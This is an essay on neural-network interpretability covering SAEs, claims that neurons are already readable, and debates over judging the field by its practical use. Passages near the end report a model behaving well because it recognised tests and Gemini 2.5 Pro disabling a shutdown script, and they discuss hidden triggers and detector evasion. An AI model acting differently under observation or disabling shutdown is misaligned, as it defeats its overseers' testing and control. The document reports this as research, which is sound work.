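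The result doesn't imply that every SAE feature is trivial. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But a high score for readable explanations cannot by itself show that a feature reflects something the network learned, so a builder who chose an SAE by that score could end up with features that only identify particular words.

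### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard examples of polysemanticity, and that they can study most neurons without first untangling the network with an SAE. He had helped establish the view he now rejects. He worked on the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented one of these examples, a neuron from the same network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

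He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

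Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron starts responding to things that resemble what it already detects, then to things that resemble those. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things. In another case quoted by Mowshowitz, a neuron in a large language model responded mainly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words containing "pr".

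The two explanations imply different things about small networks. If a network packs unrelated features together because it runs out of neurons, a smaller one should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were readable at every size. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. He attributes the confusing neurons in the original network's last layer to faults in its architecture. When he kept the size and training data the same but added improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

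For a builder, this may be the most useful claim in the essay, because it links readability to the architecture, which the builder chooses. Getting a readable network this way would also take much less computation than training the weight-sparse transformers, which needed at least 100 times the usual computing power. But InceptionV1 is an image classifier, so someone would have to repeat the comparison on language models.

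In recent transformers, an MLP neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the model's running sum, so a negative activation pushes the sum in the opposite direction from a positive one. Cammarata therefore counts the two sides, or poles, separately. The essay's best-known figure comes from his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

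He warns that these percentages depend on whether weaker activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether these weaker responses count as part of the same job is a matter of judgement. When he looked more closely at smaller samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

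### Objections and follow-up studies

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A loose definition is a serious problem for the 90% figure because a broad enough description can fit almost any group of things. The audit therefore needs a rule for rejecting descriptions that are too broad.

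The comparison with earlier work has the same difficulty. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by the team's most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Chance would usually move an estimate from a sample that size by no more than 4 points, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Mowshowitz, who considers the work good but overstated in places, also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

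Nanda's other objection would hold even if the 90% figure were right. He worries that researchers may understand some of what each neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand everything, because a neuron that is harmless alone could contribute to something harmful in combination with others. Similarly, the transistors in the MOS 6502 had simple, well-understood functions, but a list of those functions would not have explained how the chip ran Donkey Kong.

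*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Goodfire published in November, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That increase is small but not negligible. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise by about 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 difference between the retrained GPT-3 with its original settings and the one with μP.

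They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's role. Another model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This comparison is easy because most random texts mention no state, so a description of a Colorado neuron as responding to "American states" would usually pass. A harder test would use passages about other states, such as Utah.

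Simulation is a stricter test of a description. The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. They could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible label, and they pass the test of prediction for single neurons. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

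Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the name "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Its output is always the same, even though its inputs have little to do with each other. Whether the neuron has one function or two depends on the intended use. A builder who switched it off to remove the model's knowledge of the password program might also affect the model's answers about the Bible.

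An outside study checked how far the result on weak activations extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for four families of dense models:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
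|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, so the larger models are sparser by this measure. But explaining how the largest one handled a single token would still mean considering 286,000 neurons. The dense models also needed a much larger share than the 7.8% in the companion paper. Part of the difference comes from the method. The model Goodfire tested has a shared expert that is always on, which the companion paper left intact. If that expert is counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

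The study is a pseudonymous blog post with no sign of peer review, and it does not test whether neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai announced a separate study of that question, but as of late November 2026 nobody outside Goodfire seems to have repeated the audit behind the 90% figure. The companion paper includes comparisons with random directions, one kind of null model. Another useful check would be to run the audit on an untrained network. If agents also found one main job for most of its neurons, the 90% figure would be weak evidence of what Qwen3-32B had learned.

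The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate on such text and still fail on the unusual prompts that a builder most needs to know about, as the ablations did in the parentheses models. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

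### What a builder could do with a map of neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports early tests of using neurons to detect harmful text. The researchers chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A builder facing a new kind of misuse could start with neurons and switch to a probe once there were enough examples to train one.

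The neurons also steered models about as well as directions trained for steering. Given the AxBench results, a builder would want to see a comparison with prompting before using the neurons to steer a model.

A map might help more with finding what fine-tuning has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. In models that researchers had deliberately given hidden triggers or emergent misalignment, the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. It also suggested that most of the unlearning methods they tested hid hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. That could affect which unlearning method a builder chooses, though the retraining test that Guo and colleagues used on facts about athletes is a simpler check.

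None of this yet shows that a map of neurons helps people make better design decisions. An experiment could test this with a company that has ten candidate datasets for fine-tuning, some of which will cause unwanted behaviour that its usual tests miss. One team gets a short trial run on each dataset and a map that describes the neurons and shows how they changed. A second team gets the same trial runs, time and computing power, but can only read the data and question the models. A third team gets everything the first team gets, but with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons. Each team writes down which datasets it would reject, and why, before the company trains the full models. If the third team chooses as well as the first, the descriptions did not help, even if they were accurate.

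## Proposed standards for judging interpretability by its use

The experiment with shuffled descriptions would test a map of neurons by the decisions people make with it. Several researchers want to judge interpretability as a whole by its use, though they have different users in mind. Critics reply that the field is too young for this standard, and that people who must name a use in advance will miss the biggest discoveries.

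### The evidence that few findings lead to action

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts that began in February 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that engineers used very little interpretability research relative to how much was being produced. To avoid picking weak examples, he examined every paper at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and in his view none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. The sample is tiny, and he acknowledged that one of the papers was theoretical and did not aim to produce a tool.

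A broader study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024) by Marius Mosbach and others, looked at how other researchers cite interpretability papers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Hadas Orgad and others, including Mosbach, reports that researchers cite these papers mostly for their ideas, and that most citations do not credit the papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. However, citations measure influence imperfectly. Gu and Dao cited the work on induction heads when they designed Mamba, but mainly borrowed a test from it, and a company that changes a product because of an interpretability finding may never publish anything.

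Orgad and colleagues also report figures from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, another leading conference. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer said that the work was not actionable enough. The share for the whole field may be higher, since people who submit to such a workshop are presumably trying to be useful. But a single objection was enough for a paper to count. If every paper had three reviewers, and each objected to 8% of papers independently of the others, the expected share would be

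$$1 - 0.92^3 \approx 22\%.$$

The figure could therefore come from reviewers who seldom object and rarely agree with each other. Direct comparisons are stronger evidence for the complaint. In AxBench, for example, prompting steered models better than SAEs did.

Orgad and colleagues mostly blame incentives. A researcher can publish a new method without showing any application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Researchers in other areas of machine learning usually have to beat an established benchmark, but interpretability has few that everyone accepts.

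Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the complaint unfair. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find an image classifier that was then among the best. His more recent example is the influence of induction heads on state-space models, but the evidence for a direct influence is weaker than people often suggest.

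### What the proposals ask for

Casper considers an interpretation good to the extent that it is useful. Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly activates a neuron, and the image looks like a dog. The image only suggests a hypothesis. The evidence is better if the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, but the neuron may still be doing something more complicated. Casper is satisfied when the researcher ablates the neuron and the network stops recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but does everything else as well as before.

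He would accept success at any of three kinds of task: predicting how a network will handle unusual inputs, controlling it through edits, or replacing it with something simpler that does the same job. The bracket-counting circuit, fact editing and the handmade curve detectors were each an attempt at a different one of these. Casper and others also built a benchmark for the first kind. They planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier, then asked people to pick the right trigger from several choices, using pictures from nine methods for visualising what the network responds to. Even with the better methods, people were right less than half the time on average, and they did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the triggers, which is rarely possible with an ordinary network.

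Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. They grade the research on how precisely it specifies the action (concreteness) and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps (validation).

For actions that change a model's output, they add several criteria. The method should beat ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. The explanation should be faithful, meaning that it identifies the parts that cause the behaviour, and specific, meaning that changing those parts leaves unrelated behaviour alone. It should also generalise to other models and conditions. When the action is a user's decision to trust or reject an answer, they ask instead whether people do their work better with the explanation,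 which usually requires an experiment with human subjects.

The faithfulness criterion matters because an action can work even if one of the insights behind it was wrong or irrelevant. Orgad and colleagues place Meng and colleagues' fact editing in the top category for both concreteness and validation. They credit the idea that an MLP works like a lookup table, which did shape the formula for the edit. But causal tracing was also part of the justification, and Hase and colleagues found that it gave almost no help in choosing a layer. Anyone applying this standard has to ask whether the action worked and which insight led to it.

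In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a third proposal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Its main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to turn out well for humanity. Since nobody can study future systems directly, the team recommends that researchers choose an intermediate goal, called a North Star, and a proxy task they can try on present models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

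In the proposal's main example, Anthropic ran its usual tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to do this in a current model. Google DeepMind's team points out that the direction might have contained something that caused misbehaviour, but doubts that this happened.

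The team also regrets how it measured its work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The researchers learned more when they tested whether SAE features could detect harmful prompts.

They now recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

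### The case for curiosity

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue that demanding measurements too early can mislead a new field. A physicist in the 1800s, for example, could have tested every available explanation of the Sun's energy and never thought of nuclear reactions. Olah and Jermyn say established sciences can rely on summary numbers because their researchers already know which hypotheses to compare, but interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is a sensible unit.

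A single number can also hide important differences. For example, the values 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 8, 8 have the same average. Olah and Jermyn describe how summary statistics made a new way of finding features look promising, and they discovered their mistake only when they looked at the features themselves.

Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke did not need statistics to show that the cells under his microscope were real, and Olah and Jermyn give the weights between curve detectors as another example of such a pattern. They admit that researchers can easily fool themselves this way, and that a pattern counts only after researchers have ruled out every other source for it.

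The experiment by Heap and colleagues on untrained networks supports both their argument and their warning. The scores for readable explanations were the kind of metric they distrust, but the features might also have misled someone who simply looked at them.

David Bau, who leads a research group at Northeastern University, objects for a different reason. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) is adapted from a talk he gave at a workshop in December 2025, where the organisers had asked him to comment on the pragmatic proposal. Bau tells how Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope from three-fold to twenty-fold magnification. The Venetian senators doubled Galileo's salary after he showed them distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point the telescope at the sky, but when he did, he found the moons of Jupiter.

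Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The telescope in the story could also be tested in practice. Anyone who doubted what it showed could wait for the ship to arrive, so people had good reason to trust it before Galileo used it on something nobody could check.

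In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo argues more generally that it is a mistake to judge new science by the uses people can foresee. Nobody, he says, could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. In a similar comment on Google DeepMind's proposal, the commenter, apparently also Ngo, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Sorby's photographs of steel would have failed the ten-year requirement, since he waited about twenty years to follow them up.

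### Replies, and the risk of a bad proxy

Google DeepMind's team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team expects researchers to do too much of this work because they enjoy it. It recommends exploring freely for a set period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that would test the result. Researchers may keep exploring after that if they have good reason to.

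The historical examples also leave out the curious people who found nothing. Newton and Darwin show that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, and one would need to know that to decide how to divide a research budget. Ngo conceded in 2023 that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

A more awkward problem for the pragmatic proposal is that the Anthropic team behind its main example, led by Jack Lindsey, doesn't fully follow its advice. Google DeepMind itself says that Lindsey's team explores freely until it understands a behaviour, and finds objective tasks useful for checking the result but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually good at this and doubts that most researchers could do the same. That may be right, but the example supports testing an insight at the end more than letting a task guide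 the research from the start.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree with Bau. They want researchers to track whether findings lead to action, but they do not require every project to lead to action immediately. They take his argument to be that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. But Bau also thinks that questions about thought and meaning deserve answers even without a practical reason. This is a disagreement about what the research is for, so better tracking of practical results cannot settle it.

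People may get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". Suppose, hypothetically, that 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark include an admission. The detector scores 95%. If only 10 of every 100 lies from a later model include an admission, the same detector catches 10%.

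A test that the team admires had a similar problem. Researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. The investigators also received a dataset that included the documents used to implant the goal, so some of them could succeed with little more than a sophisticated text search. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy task could diverge from its purpose, and to replace it when it does. This advice is sensible, but following it requires the same judgement that proxy tasks are meant to constrain.

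### Findings for users, auditors and builders

The proposals differ on whose decisions and which goals count. Orgad and colleagues include model builders, auditors, regulators, and doctors who decide whether to trust a diagnosis. Google DeepMind's team cares mainly about safety, so a more efficient architecture would not count for much by itself. Design-relevant knowledge is narrower than actionable knowledge in that only a builder's choices count, but it covers gains in performance and efficiency as well as safety.

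Orgad and colleagues rate a chess study among their best examples. In it, Schut and others found concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. The finding is actionable because the players could act on what they learned. But it isn't design-relevant, because it doesn't show how to train a stronger chess program or what any change to AlphaZero's training would do.

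The result on Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the boundary. An auditor can use it to reject the score of 0%, which might affect whether a company releases the model, but it doesn't show which change in training would reduce the 8%. A reader of Google DeepMind's proposal asked whether Anthropic had considered permanently applying the direction in reverse in the released model, so that the model always behaved as if someone were testing it. The strength of the direction would then be a design variable. A builder would still have to find out whether this made the model less useful and whether the good behaviour lasted outside the tests.

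Some findings help both groups. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Agia and others, who estimated which recorded demonstrations were harming a robot's learning. Removing those demonstrations was a design choice, and it gave state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

A finding can also be design-relevant without being actionable in their sense. A builder can use Gao and colleagues' results on weight-sparse models to choose between a readable model and one that needs less compute. But the definition of "actionable" requires a goal outside interpretability, and readability is a goal within it. The finding would become actionable only once someone used the readable model for another purpose, such as finding errors.

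Builders and auditors may want to use the same finding for incompatible purposes, because a builder who trains a model against a probe can make that probe unreliable for the auditor.
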